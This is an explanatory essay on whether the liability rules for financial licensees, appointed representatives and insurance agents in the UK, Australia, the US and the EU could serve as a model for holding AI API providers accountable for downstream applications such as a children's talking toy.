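# Licensee Responsibility for Representatives as a Model for API Provider Accountability

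## Licensees, representatives and the AI supply chain

In financial services, a firm usually needs a regulator's licence before it may advise the public on investments, arrange a mortgage or sell insurance. Many of the people who do this work are representatives, who have no licence of their own and trade under that of another firm, the licensee. The licensee has to supervise its representatives and is responsible for what they do. Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union all have some version of this arrangement. It may also be useful for AI, because companies that run AI models now sell access to many other businesses, and nobody has settled how far the seller should be responsible for what those businesses build.

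An investment adviser in Leeds might work under her own trading name without a licence from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. If a larger firm has accepted responsibility for her advice in a written contract, a client who receives bad advice can pursue that firm. A company that makes a talking teddy bear might likewise rent its AI model from an API provider, a firm that runs a model and sells other firms' software access to it through an application programming interface (API). If the bear says something dangerous to a four-year-old, the parents can complain to the toymaker, but it is much less clear whether the API provider owes them anything. OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy over a talking teddy bear, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

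### Trading under another firm's licence

The "general prohibition" in section 19 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity unless they are authorised (licensed) or exempt. This lets the FCA vet firms before the public deals with them and withdraw their authorisation later. Authorised firms must also obey the FCA's rules. Their clients can take disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and if a firm cannot pay what it owes, a compensation scheme covers some claims up to a limit.

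The main reason for letting some small advisers skip that process is the money and time it would take to put them all through it. HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026), a consultation on reforming the UK system, defends the arrangement as a low-cost way for new firms to enter the market and draw on the experience of the established firm above them. One stated purpose of the rules in the FCA's *SUP 12 Appointed representatives*, a chapter of the regulator's handbook, is to give clients the same protection as if they had dealt with the licensee itself.

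The exemption is in section 39 of the 2000 Act, and anyone who meets its conditions is an "appointed representative". The person must not already be authorised, though there is an exception for some credit firms. They must have a contract with an authorised firm, called the "principal", for business of a kind on a government list, which includes advising on investments but not handling compensation claims for a fee. The principal must have accepted responsibility in writing for all or part of that business, and this written acceptance sets the scope of the representative's authority. With a few exceptions, the principal's own permission must also cover the activity.

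The licensee has two separate obligations. Under the rule of attribution in section 39, it is responsible for what the representative does or fails to do in the accepted business, to the same extent as if it had expressly permitted it. It also has a duty to supervise, which means that before appointing a representative and throughout the appointment, it must have reasonable grounds to believe that the representative is solvent and suitable, and that the licensee itself has the controls and resources to monitor them.

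A firm's responsibility for its representative's advice is separate from its duty to supervise her. Suppose the Leeds adviser's firm supervises her properly. It checks her qualifications and finances, reads a sample of her files every month and sits in on meetings. She then tells a client to move his pension into an unsuitable investment. The firm has not breached its duty to supervise, but it owes the client redress, and for regulatory purposes it has itself given unsuitable advice, because her act counts as its act. Now suppose instead that the firm appoints her and never opens a file, and that she is an excellent adviser. No client has lost anything, so there is nothing to claim, but the firm has still broken the FCA's rules on oversight and the regulator can act against it.

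The rules attribute a representative's conduct to the licensee only within the business for which the licensee has accepted responsibility. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes a case in which the Court of Appeal held, for this reason, that a licensee called Sense was not liable for an investment fraud by one of its representatives. The ombudsman currently has to reject such complaints unless the licensee is responsible on some other ground, such as the general law of agency. HM Treasury wants to let the ombudsman consider them against the representative directly.

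The UK regime began with the Financial Services Act 1986. Section 44, in *Part I Regulation of Investment Business*, covered a narrow set of activities, chiefly finding customers for investments and advising people about them. The representative worked under a contract for services, as a contractor rather than an employee. The licensee was responsible for anything the representative "said or done or omitted" in the accepted business, as if the licensee had expressly authorised it. In 2000 Parliament extended the regime to much more of the financial sector and kept nearly the same formula, but dropped the word "said". This presumably changed nothing for human advisers, since giving bad advice is itself an act.

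At the end of September 2026, 2,380 UK licensees had 33,311 appointed representatives between them, about 14 each, according to FCA figures in Professional Adviser's *AR numbers fall despite generating £13bn in regulated revenue* (2026). Of the representatives, 20,433 were full ones. The other 12,878 were introducers, who may only pass customers to the licensee and distribute certain kinds of advertising, so the average licensee has fewer than nine representatives who can do anything riskier. The FCA's *Appointed representatives data* puts the representatives' regulated revenue for 2025 at about £13.1 billion, including £4.0 billion from general insurance and protection and £3.3 billion from consumer finance.

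Fourteen is a number that a compliance department can cope with. An API provider with fourteen customers would be out of business.

### What happens when the bear talks

The child asks the bear a question. In a typical design, the bear sends the recording to the toymaker's server, which turns it into text and puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written by the toymaker and never seen by the child, such as to play a friendly bear and avoid frightening subjects. The server sends the prompt and question together to the API provider as the input. The provider runs the model and returns an output, which the toymaker's software reads aloud. The provider bills the toymaker, usually by the amount of text going in and out. The parents paid the toymaker once for the bear and may never learn the provider's name.

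In this arrangement the toymaker is the downstream developer, the bear is the downstream application and the child is the end user. There is often another company between the toymaker and the model's developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer models through their cloud services, including models that other firms trained, so the toymaker's contract may be with a cloud reseller instead of the developer. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the similar example of a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a third adds safety filters and company knowledge, and users then personalise it. None of them necessarily sees or controls what the others have done.

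All this is usually called the AI supply chain, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a network, in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. A single firm can hold several positions. OpenAI, for example, runs a research lab, provides models to other businesses and operates its own chatbot. The study collected more than 13,000 public documents, starting from searches on 36 model providers, and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals and that coverage is best around the large providers. A toymaker doesn't issue a press release when it opens an API account, so the map is likely to be least complete for downstream developers of this kind. Licensees, by contrast, report on their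 representatives to the FCA every year, and the regulator can count them all. Probably nobody except the providers and resellers could do the same for downstream developers.

The toymaker and the provider each have some control over the bear. The toymaker chooses the model, writes the system prompt, and decides what age group to sell to, what the packaging promises and whether to add its own filters. The provider trains the model, sets the terms of use and can close the account. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that when instructions conflict, the model developer's take priority over the deployer's (here, the toymaker's), and the deployer's take priority over the user's. Within the limits that the provider sets, though, the toymaker decides most of what makes the product a children's toy.

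Some customers go further and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on their own data. This makes it harder to say whose product the result is, because neither the provider nor the customer could have made it alone. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the provider supplies the base model and computing power, the customer supplies specialist data and expertise, and the provider earns money from the fine-tuning itself. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that developers who modify a model may lack the information about it needed to spot the risks they create, while the firm that trained it is unlikely to foresee every modification.

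This arrangement somewhat resembles the one between a licensee and its representatives, since many small firms depend on a large one and the public deals only with the small ones. But the two differ even before the question of control arises. The Leeds adviser would be breaking the law without her licensee, whereas the toymaker relies on the API provider for a capability, not for permission. No general prohibition stops unlicensed firms from selling talking toys, and the API provider has no licence to share. Applying the financial model to AI would mean first creating a licence, or else attaching the responsibility to something that already exists, such as the API contract.

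### Similar names and earlier proposals

The "authorised representative" in the EU's AI Act is a contact point for regulators and does not sell anything to the public under the provider's name. Article 54, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the authorities. *Article 22* creates the same role for providers of high-risk AI systems. In finance the licensee supervises its representative, but under article 54 the representative checks the provider's compliance, and must resign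 and tell the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. The term is especially confusing for Australians, whose financial services law uses "authorised representative" for what the British call an appointed representative. The EU's own counterpart in investment business is the "tied agent".

No one appears to have proposed the tie between licensee and representative, by name, as a model for API providers. The financial comparison that caught on in 2026 is with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and the debate around it is about who should oversee the AI labs. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers, the firms registered to trade securities, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Thomas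 made the proposal in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for something similar in July, shortly before Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan of his own. In Thomas's design, the members would be the developers of the largest models, and the new body's staff would audit how members train, test and monitor their models. A critique from the Cato Institute argues that one body would end up with too much power and that several specialised ones, each answering to an existing agency, would be better.

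Oddly, the FINRA comparison leaves out much of the system around FINRA. Broker-dealers must supervise their own salespeople, the registered representatives, and much of American securities regulation consists of checking whether they do. The AI proposals copy the body at the top but include little about a member's responsibility for the firms beneath it.

Williams and colleagues come closer in substance. They expect that rules on firms that train models will have to include some duty to reduce the risks from what customers do to those models, for example by restricting which modifications they allow. They draw comparisons with medicines, aircraft, chemicals and food, but not with finance. They also define "downstream developer" more narrowly, as a firm that modifies a model, so a toymaker who used one unmodified would fall outside their scope. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) borrows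 from the law of agency, the general law on when one person answers for another's acts, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. There the "agent" is the software, whereas in the licensee model the toymaker takes the adviser's place.

A legislator could adopt only parts of the financial regime. Attribution alone would let the parents claim against the API provider for what the bear said, however careful the provider had been. A duty to supervise, without attribution, might give the parents no claim, but a regulator could penalise a provider that never looked at what the toymaker was selling. Either rule would be hard on a provider that didn't control which customers it accepted, since a firm that takes on anyone with a payment card has little chance of supervising them all afterwards. The legislator would also need to ensure that claims could be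 paid, because claims generated by a few bad representatives can exhaust a licensee's money, and the loss then falls on the clients or whoever funds the compensation scheme.

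## When a licensee answers for its representative's conduct

If a law let the parents of the child with the talking bear claim against the API provider, the provider would probably reply that it never agreed to its model being used in a toy. Financial licensees likewise respond to claims over a representative's misconduct by saying they never agreed to it, and how well this defence works depends on the jurisdiction. In Australia it almost never works against a client. In the United Kingdom it can defeat the client's main claim if the licensee correctly worded the limits on what it agreed to. In the United States the quality of the licensee's supervision often matters more, and in the European Union much depends on the member state.

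### Australia: the client need not know the limits

Sections 917A to 917F of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 cover a licensee's employees and directors as well as the outside advisers it authorises. Under the reliance test in section 917A, the representative's conduct must relate to a financial service and be something a client could reasonably be expected to rely on, and the client must have relied on it in good faith. A client who knows that the adviser is forging a document, and goes along with it for a share of the money, has not relied on the conduct in good faith.

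If the client passes the test and the representative has only one licensee, section 917B of the *Corporations Act 2001* (as published by AustLII) makes the licensee responsible to the client "whether or not the representative's conduct is within authority". (Section 917C divides responsibility when there are several licensees.) The limits on an adviser's authority are in her contract with the licensee, which the client has never read. The licensee chose the adviser and wrote the contract, so it bears the risk that she ignores it.

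Section 917D contains the only exception. The licensee is not responsible if the conduct was outside the representative's authority and the representative told the client so before the client relied on the conduct. The disclosure must be as clear and prominent as a person would reasonably need, in AustLII's text, "for the purpose of deciding whether to acquire the relevant financial service", so a line on page 40 of a brochure is unlikely to be enough. An honest adviser can make this disclosure when a client asks about something she isn't allowed to advise on, but the exception is of little use to the licensee of a dishonest adviser, who has no reason to make it.

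A licensee that is responsible under these rules is liable for the client's loss, and section 917F gives the client the same remedies against the licensee as against the representative. The two are jointly and severally liable, so the client can recover the full amount from either one if the other can't pay. The licensee can't contract out of this liability, but it can have the representative agree to reimburse it.

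Attribution under these sections serves to compensate clients and doesn't by itself expose the licensee to fines. The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), needs a separate provision for those. It had one in *ASIC v Westpac* (2019), which Bright Law's *Liability of financial services licensee for financial advice by its representative* summarises. In 2013 and 2014 a Westpac financial planner, Mr Sinha, advised four couples on their pensions and insurance. All four moved into products from Westpac or its associates, and Sinha received a share of the resulting fees and commissions. His advice was deficient in process and substance, and it breached his legal duties, including the duty to act in the client's best interests. Westpac admitted that it had itself broken the law as the "responsible licensee", and that it had failed in its general duty to see that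 its services were provided efficiently, honestly and fairly. The Federal Court set the total penalty at A$9.15 million. The judge found that Westpac ought to have known of the risk, because internal reviews had brought Sinha's conduct to the attention of senior officers.

The case is less useful as a precedent for API providers than the size of the penalty suggests. Section 961K(2), under which Sinha's breaches counted as Westpac's own, applies to employees and similar staff but not to authorised representatives, the outside advisers who work under a licence. To penalise a licensee for an authorised representative's breach, ASIC has to show that the licensee failed to take reasonable steps to make the representative comply. An Australian licensee must compensate an outside adviser's clients regardless of fault, but it pays a penalty only if it was itself at fault. A toymaker with an API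 account is much more like an outside adviser than an employee such as Sinha.

### United Kingdom: what the licensee agreed to

The UK rule, section 39(3) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, makes a licensee responsible only for business it has accepted in writing, and has no equivalent of section 917B. The licensee's lawyers usually draft that acceptance, so the courts have had to decide how much a licensee can leave out.

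The first appeal on the question was *Anderson v Sense Network* (2019), in which Sense escaped liability for its representative's fraud. The representative was Midas, a small advisory firm in Scotland controlled by Alistair Greig. According to Mills & Reeve, Midas told its clients that Greig had access to a special high-interest account at the bank RBS with guaranteed returns. No such account existed. Greig was running a Ponzi scheme, which used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. He had started it before Midas joined Sense, and he took steps to hide it. Mr Justice Jacobs recounts in the High Court judgment that an informant's evidence led to a raid on Midas's offices by the FCA and the police, and then to enforcement action in September 2014.

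Ninety-five investors sued Sense, with twelve as lead claimants, according to Crimeline's *Anderson v Sense Network Ltd*. They argued that Sense should have detected the scheme. Hailsham Chambers' *Anderson v Sense Network*, a note from the barristers who acted for Sense, explains that the High Court rejected this argument. Their other argument, which did not depend on fault, was that Sense had accepted responsibility for Midas's investment advice and that this case involved such advice.

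Midas's contract covered only business "using a Company Agency", meaning products from institutions with which Sense had an agreement. But the investors argued that a licensee had to accept responsibility for a whole category of business, such as advising on investments. Although section 39 refers to "the whole or part of that business", they read this as only allowing a representative to have more than one licensee. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that a representative or licensee may know only some kinds of product and that it can make sense to limit the appointment to those. That December, Hailsham Chambers reported that the Supreme Court had refused to hear a further appeal because the application raised no arguable point of law.

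A licensee cannot use this to escape responsibility for bad advice by writing a contract that permits only good advice. The Court of Appeal distinguished between what business the representative may do and how she must do it, and only limits on the first reduce the licensee's responsibility. If the licensee tells her to recommend only suitable investments and she recommends an unsuitable one, she has done permitted business badly, and the licensee is responsible. Lord Justice Richards, who wrote the judgment, thought the two would rarely be hard to tell apart.

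The rare case reached the High Court four years later, as *KVB Consultants v Jacob Hopkins McKenzie*. The UK Supreme Court gave the final judgment in 2026, as *Kession Capital Ltd (in Liquidation) (Appellant) v KVB Consultants Ltd and others*. Kession was a licensee whose FCA permission excluded retail clients, the ordinary members of the public who get the most protection. In June 2015 it appointed Jacob Hopkins McKenzie (JHM) as its representative, for a fixed monthly fee, to promote schemes for buying, developing and selling residential property. The contract repeatedly barred JHM from dealing with retail clients.

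JHM classified all its investors as professionals. The schemes failed, and investors who had put in £1.7 million between them got nothing back. All but one of the claimants said they had really been retail clients. JHM and the scheme companies were insolvent and JHM's controlling director was bankrupt, which left Kession as the firm to sue, though by the end it was in liquidation too. Peters & Peters' *One less deep pocket?* (2026) points out that a firm in Kession's position is often the only one worth suing.

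The High Court and a majority of the Court of Appeal thought "no retail clients" was an instruction about how JHM should do its business, rather than a limit on what business it could do. Their best argument was that JHM had to classify each client itself, much as an adviser has to judge whether an investment suits someone. If the licensee leaves that decision to the representative, it should answer for wrong decisions as well as right ones. The High Court judge, Paul Stanley KC, also warned that a good drafter can turn almost any instruction into a limit on the business, for example by rewriting "do not market to retail clients" as "you may market only to professional clients". Treating the restriction as a limit would also be perverse, since real professionals could claim against the licensee while members of the public wrongly labelled as professionals could not.

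The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the majority's decision in April 2026. Lord Richards, who had also written the *Anderson* judgment, held that dealing with retail clients is a "part" of an investment business in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the regulatory system treats it as one, with separate rules, staff qualifications and permissions. Classifying a client is usually simple, and anyone who doesn't clearly qualify as a professional counts as retail. On the majority's view, Kession would have been responsible for a kind of business that the FCA had not allowed Kession itself to do.

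Lord Richards also relied on a point that is important for AI, which is that section 39 exempts a representative from needing a licence for exactly the business its licensee is responsible for. If Kession had been responsible for JHM's retail business, JHM would have been legally entitled to do it. Kession was not responsible, so JHM was not exempt. A representative that deals with retail clients in breach of its contract therefore commits a criminal offence, and its clients can generally refuse to be bound by the agreements. Lord Richards thought that section 39 protects the public mainly by keeping unqualified firms out of retail business, and only secondarily by giving clients someone to sue.

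That is a reasonable account of the statute, but it is little comfort to the people who were sold JHM's schemes despite the exclusion in the contract. The court also observed that responsibility gives the licensee a real interest in the representative's good conduct. This counts against its conclusion, because a licensee with no responsibility for misclassified clients has less reason to check whether they were classified correctly.

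The law firm CMS had cautioned in *s.39 FSMA and the scope of a Principal's liability* that the outcome in *Anderson* might depend on its particular facts, since Sense had supervised properly and Greig had hidden the fraud. That looks less likely after *Kession*, because the Supreme Court decided the point from the words and purpose of section 39 and made no finding that Kession had supervised well. DWF's *What does the Supreme Court decision in Kession mean for Principals* (2026) concludes that section 39 does not make licensees a "universal backstop".

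Clients still have other ways to hold a licensee liable. They can claim damages for a breach of the FCA's supervision rules, as the investors in *Kession* also tried to do, though the High Court declined to decide that claim in their favour without a trial. They can also argue that the representative was the licensee's agent under the general law, and *Anderson* left open whether a licensee might be vicariously liable at common law. Lord Richards added that the FCA may well be able to make licensees responsible for all categories of client through its own rules. The government has so far concentrated on vetting. A bill would require the FCA to check that a licensee is fit to oversee representatives. It was at committee stage in the Commons in November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

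### United States and European Union

One way an American client can hold the firm liable is through the ordinary law of employment and agency. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their job. A firm is also liable for an agent's fraud if the firm's own behaviour made the agent appear to have authority, for example by giving him an office, business cards and its letterhead. Careful supervision is no defence to either claim. The first claim can fail when a salesman steals for himself, because he may be acting entirely outside his job.

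The other route is section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Anyone who "controls" a person who breaks the securities laws is liable along with that person, unless the controller acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. In *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990), a salesman registered with the broker-dealer Titan had taken clients' money for himself. Titan argued that he was an independent contractor. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Titan controlled him anyway, because he could reach the securities market only through a broker-dealer and the law required Titan to supervise him.

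The court also required Titan to prove its good faith by showing that it had maintained and enforced a reasonable system of supervision. Clients did not have to show that Titan had taken part in the fraud. Titan could not use section 20(a) to escape employer liability, because the court held that the statute had added to the older law without replacing it. Some other appeals courts, including the one covering New York, require clients to prove that the controlling firm was in some way a culpable participant.

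In effect, section 20(a) combines the two obligations that UK and Australian law keep apart. The firm is responsible for its representative's conduct unless it proves that it supervised the representative properly.

In the EU, article 29 of MiFID II, the 2014 directive on investment services, allows a "tied agent" to act for only one investment firm. That firm remains "fully and unconditionally responsible" for whatever the agent does or fails to do when acting on its behalf. The agent must tell clients which firm he represents. HM Treasury explains that he can also work in other member states under his firm's authorisation, so a client in Milan may have an agent whose firm is in Dublin.

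"Unconditionally" seems to exclude a defence of good supervision. However, the words "when acting on behalf of" the firm leave a gap like the one that decided the British cases. Because a directive works through national legislation, clients normally rely on their own country's version, and Italy's is generous to them. Under article 31 of its consolidated finance law, the firm is jointly liable for harm that its agents do to others, even when the agent's conduct is a crime. Italian courts ask whether the agent's job made the wrong possible, which is easier to show than that the firm authorised the deal.

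### One fraud in four legal systems

An adviser works under a single licensee, and her contract allows her to sell only products from a list of approved providers. She tells twenty clients about a nonexistent property fund that she says pays 9% a year, collects 50,000 in local currency from each, and spends the money. Her emails carry the licensee's logo, but the licensee knew nothing about the fund. She is now bankrupt.

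In Australia, the clients can sue the licensee for their full loss. They need to prove that the adviser was its representative, that her advice related to a financial service, and that they reasonably relied on it in good faith. It doesn't matter that the fund wasn't on the licensee's approved list unless she clearly told them so before they paid. The licensee's best argument would be that particular clients didn't reasonably rely on her advice. For example, a client who paid into her personal account after a friend had warned him that the fund was fake might fail that test.

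British clients would very likely lose the section 39(3) claim, because a restriction to approved providers is the kind that defeated the claim in *Anderson*. They would instead have to show that the licensee broke the supervision rules and that proper checks would have prevented the loss, or persuade a court that the licensee was responsible under the law of agency, where the logo might help. If the contract, which none of the clients had seen, had allowed her to advise on investments on condition that she recommended suitable ones, the licensee would owe the whole million.

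In the United States, selling investments without the firm's knowledge is common enough to have a name, "selling away". The American clients would need to prove that the representative committed securities fraud, which means showing that she deceived them deliberately or recklessly. In California, where *Hollinger* applies, the firm would then have to prove that it had a proper system of supervision and used it, which would be difficult if it had never read her emails. In New York, the clients would probably also need evidence that the firm was culpable. In either state, they could also claim that the firm had given her apparent authority.

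In the EU, the firm's lawyers would say that the representative was acting for herself. An Italian client could answer that she met him, won his trust and took his money through the job the firm had given her, and he would have a good chance of recovering from the firm. The outcome could be different in another member state.

| | What the clients must prove | What protects the licensee | Likely result |
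|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A financial service, reasonable reliance in good faith, loss | Clear disclosure before the client relied | Licensee pays |
| United Kingdom | Conduct within the accepted business | A written limit on the kind of business | Section 39(3) claim fails; supervision and agency claims remain |
| United States | Fraud by the adviser and control by the firm; in some courts, the firm's culpability as well | Proof of proper supervision | Depends on the firm's records and on the court |
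| European Union | The agent acted on the firm's behalf, as national law defines it | Showing that the agent acted for herself | Varies; good prospects in Italy |

### The accepted business of an API provider

None of these rules fits the toymaker perfectly, because a representative acts for the licensee and the toymaker acts for itself. A similar problem has recently come up in Australian law. Mondaq's *Practical implications for authorised representatives of ASIC v BPS Financial appeal decision* discusses new fund managers who market their own funds under the licence of another firm, which may have had no part in developing them. After the appeal court's decision, some of those managers may not be acting in a "representative capacity", in which case they can't rely on the licence. Most downstream developers are in that position. The bear, for example, is the toymaker's product, and the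 API provider didn't design it. A rule for AI would therefore have to attach responsibility to the supply of the model, whether or not the customer acts on the provider's behalf.

A rule on the British pattern would also need a document in which the provider accepts responsibility for particular business. Ordinary API contracts don't contain one. The closest thing is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model and leaves the rest open. To copy section 39(3), legislators would have to require a written description of each application the provider accepts responsibility for, such as "a talking toy for children aged four to eight, sold in the UK".

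On the reasoning in *Kession*, whether the provider is responsible for the bear after a breach of the usage policy depends on which rule the toymaker broke. If the policy bans products for young children, and the toymaker signed up claiming to make software for teachers, the provider would not be responsible, because the ban concerns a category of users. If the provider accepted the toy on condition that it never discuss sex or weapons, and the bear does so, the provider would be responsible, because the toymaker has run a permitted product badly.

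A condition that the toymaker keep the provider's safety filter on is harder to classify. It reads like an instruction about how to run the toy, but if the provider defines the accepted business as "toys operating with the safety filter", a toy without the filter is arguably a different business. Lord Richards expected such difficulties to be rare in finance, where the regulator has already sorted clients and products into categories. Software has few official categories of this kind, so providers would invent their own, and Stanley's warning about skilful drafting would apply more strongly.

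In the British system, exclusions have force because of the general prohibition, and AI has no such prohibition. If an API provider excluded children's toys, it would avoid responsibility for them, but a toymaker could still legally sell one. The provider would also keep collecting fees if it didn't look closely, so it would have an incentive to write a long list of exclusions and enforce it lightly. The rule would only work if selling a children's AI toy were illegal unless some provider had accepted responsibility for it, or if a separate duty to supervise penalised providers that ignored their own exclusions.

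Under a rule like Australia's, the provider's usage policy would not affect the parents' claim. The provider would owe them compensation even if the toymaker had lied to get its account, unless the toymaker had clearly told them, before they relied on the bear, that the provider had not approved the model for toys. A warning on the front of the box might be enough. Part of the rule's appeal is that few toymakers would want to print one.

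This would give the provider a strong reason to find out who its customers are, and a reason to drop many of them. A provider with 100,000 small developers who each pay $20 a month would earn $24 million a year. If one developer in 10,000 caused a $500,000 claim each year, claims would total $5 million, which the provider could cover by raising its prices by about a fifth. At one in 2,000, claims would total $25 million, more than its revenue. These numbers are invented, and nobody yet has good figures for the real rate. But a provider that couldn't distinguish the dangerous developers from the safe ones would have to charge them all for the risk or stop serving small firms.

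The Australian reliance test would usefully limit the provider's liability in some cases. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, and then hurts himself following them, has probably not relied on it in good faith. But the test would also exclude people who ought to have a claim. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video never relied on the application that made it. Financial attribution rules were developed for clients who lose money on advice, and many of the people harmed by AI applications are not clients of anyone in the chain.

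An American-style rule would let the provider off if it could prove that it had supervised the toymaker properly. This would be easier on small developers, because a provider with good controls wouldn't have to raise its prices to cover every accident, but some families would have no claim against the provider. The rule would also depend on how control is defined. *Hollinger* treated the broker-dealer as a controller because its salesmen had no other way into the market, but a toymaker can usually switch to another model. If courts decided control case by case, a provider that reviewed applications and read system prompts would look more like a controller than one that did nothing, and so would be easier to sue. A legislator could avoid this by writing into the statute that anyone who sells access to a model for use in a children's product controls that use, whether or not they monitor it.

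## Insurance agents, brokers and applications that use several models

A talking bear's software might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model from another company, and have a third company's model check each answer before the child hears it. If the bear then says something dangerous, any of the three API providers might be responsible, and each can blame the other two. EU investment law avoids this problem by limiting a tied agent to one firm, but insurance law can't avoid it because many insurance agents sell for several competing companies at once.

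### Whose agent is the seller?

In a dispute over an insurance sale, courts usually ask first whether the seller was acting for the insurer or for the buyer. Suppose Maria applies for life insurance and tells the seller, who is filling in the form, that she had a heart attack three years ago. He writes "no" next to the question about heart disease, she signs without checking the form, and she dies within the year. The insurer finds the hospital records and refuses to pay.

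If the man was the insurer's agent, American courts generally treat the insurer as knowing what he knew. In their view, it sold the policy knowing about the heart attack, so it has to pay. If he was Maria's broker, she told only her own adviser, and the insurer received only a false form. Her family may have a claim against the broker, but probably not on the policy.

In *Union Mutual v. Wilkinson* (1871), the US Supreme Court held an insurer to its policy even though the agent had written a wrong answer on the application. The English Court of Appeal was harsher on the buyer in *Newsholme* (1929), where it decided that an agent who filled in the form did so on the buyer's behalf, although the insurer paid him to find customers. For British consumers, the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 now makes the seller the insurer's agent if he is the insurer's appointed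 representative or if the insurer expressly authorised him to collect the buyer's answers. Otherwise he is presumed to act for the buyer, unless the circumstances suggest that he acts for the insurer. He is more likely to be the insurer's agent if he places that type of insurance with only one company, and more likely to be the buyer's if he charges the buyer a fee or promises an impartial search of the market.

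A seller who represents an insurer can commit it through his actual or apparent authority. His actual authority covers what the insurer has told him he may do and whatever is reasonably necessary to do it. His apparent authority covers what the insurer's own behaviour has led the buyer to believe he may do. Suppose an agent's contract lets him grant immediate cover on houses worth up to $500,000, but he signs a temporary cover note for a $700,000 house, which burns down that night. He had no actual authority to cover that house, but the insurer supplied the forms and let him hand them out, so the owner probably has cover. A stranger who printed the same forms himself would not bind the insurer, however convincing he was, because the insurer did nothing to make him look like its agent.

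### Four kinds of seller

A tied agent, usually called a captive agent in the United States, sells for one insurer. Buyers can generally hold that insurer to the agent's statements about the cover. However, application forms often state that only an officer of the company may change the policy's terms, and a buyer who signed such a form will struggle to argue that the agent appeared to have that authority.

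An independent agent has contracts with several insurers and becomes the agent of whichever one's policy she is selling. This works well for promises, because a promise is normally about a particular policy, but it is harder to apply to knowledge. For example, a customer buying car insurance from company A in March tells her that he runs a bakery from his kitchen. In June she sells him home insurance from company B, on a form that doesn't mention the bakery. American courts have disagreed about whether company B should be treated as knowing about it, and many ask whether the agent still had the fact in mind when she made the second sale.

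A broker acts for the buyer, so the buyer normally can't hold the insurer to what the broker said. But in some American states, a buyer who has paid the premium to a broker is treated as having paid the insurer, even if the broker spends the money. Courts also look at what the seller did, not just the seller's title. The same person can act for the buyer when choosing a policy and for the insurer when collecting the premium.

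A managing general agent (MGA) has the most power. The *State Licensing Handbook* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of American state insurance regulators, describes an MGA as a seller that an insurer authorises to manage all or part of the insurer's business in a territory. An MGA may underwrite (decide which risks to accept, and on what terms), issue policies, pay claims and appoint other agents. The insurer may learn of a new policy only when the MGA sends its accounts.

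| Seller | Acts for | Do the seller's statements bind the insurer? | Does the insurer count as knowing what the buyer told the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied agent | One insurer | Yes, within actual or apparent authority | Generally yes |
| Independent agent | The insurer whose policy she is selling | Yes, but only that insurer | Yes for that sale; courts differ on facts from other sales |
| Broker | The buyer | Generally no | Generally no |
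| Managing general agent | The insurer | Yes, including decisions to accept a risk | Yes |

### What American insurers have to check

Many states require an insurer to tell the regulator which agents represent it. Under the NAIC's model law on licensing insurance sellers, the insurer files a notice of appointment within 15 days of signing the agency contract or receiving the agent's first application. An independent agent who sells for six companies therefore has six appointments on file. A regulator that found a dangerous AI application, by contrast, would have to ask the developer which models the application used.

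MGAs get much closer attention. The NAIC's *Managing General Agents Act* (2002), model law number 225, is a template for state legislatures. It applies to a firm that manages some of an insurer's business and, in any quarter or year, underwrites premiums of at least 5% of the insurer's surplus (roughly, its assets minus its debts). The firm must also either handle claims above $10,000 each or negotiate reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. For an insurer with a surplus of $40 million, the premium threshold is $2 million.

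A firm can cross that line without anyone deciding to make it an MGA, because the definition covers firms acting "with or without the authority" of the insurer. The insurer must therefore check its books every quarter for sellers that have become MGAs, and those sellers must comply with the Act within 30 days. API providers could easily copy this rule because they already measure each customer's use for billing. A law could impose heavier duties on both the provider and the developer once the developer's use passed a certain volume.

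The contract between an insurer and a managing general agent (MGA) must specify which types of risk the MGA may accept, where, up to what amount and with what exclusions, and how much premium it may take in a year. The insurer must approve advertising in writing before the MGA uses it, and can copy all records of the insurer's business. The MGA may not appoint another MGA beneath it. Some MGAs earn a share of the profits and also estimate how much the insurer will eventually pay in claims, so they can increase their own pay by estimating low. The Act makes them wait one year for their share of profits on property insurance and five years on casualty insurance, where claims tend to arrive later.

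The insurer must also review the MGA's underwriting and claims work on site at least twice a year. It must hold financial statements that prove the MGA is solvent, and if the MGA sets aside reserves for claims, an actuary must give an opinion on them every year. The insurer must tell the state within 30 days when it hires or drops an MGA. This supervision does not reduce the insurer's responsibility, because section 6 treats the MGA's acts as the insurer's own.

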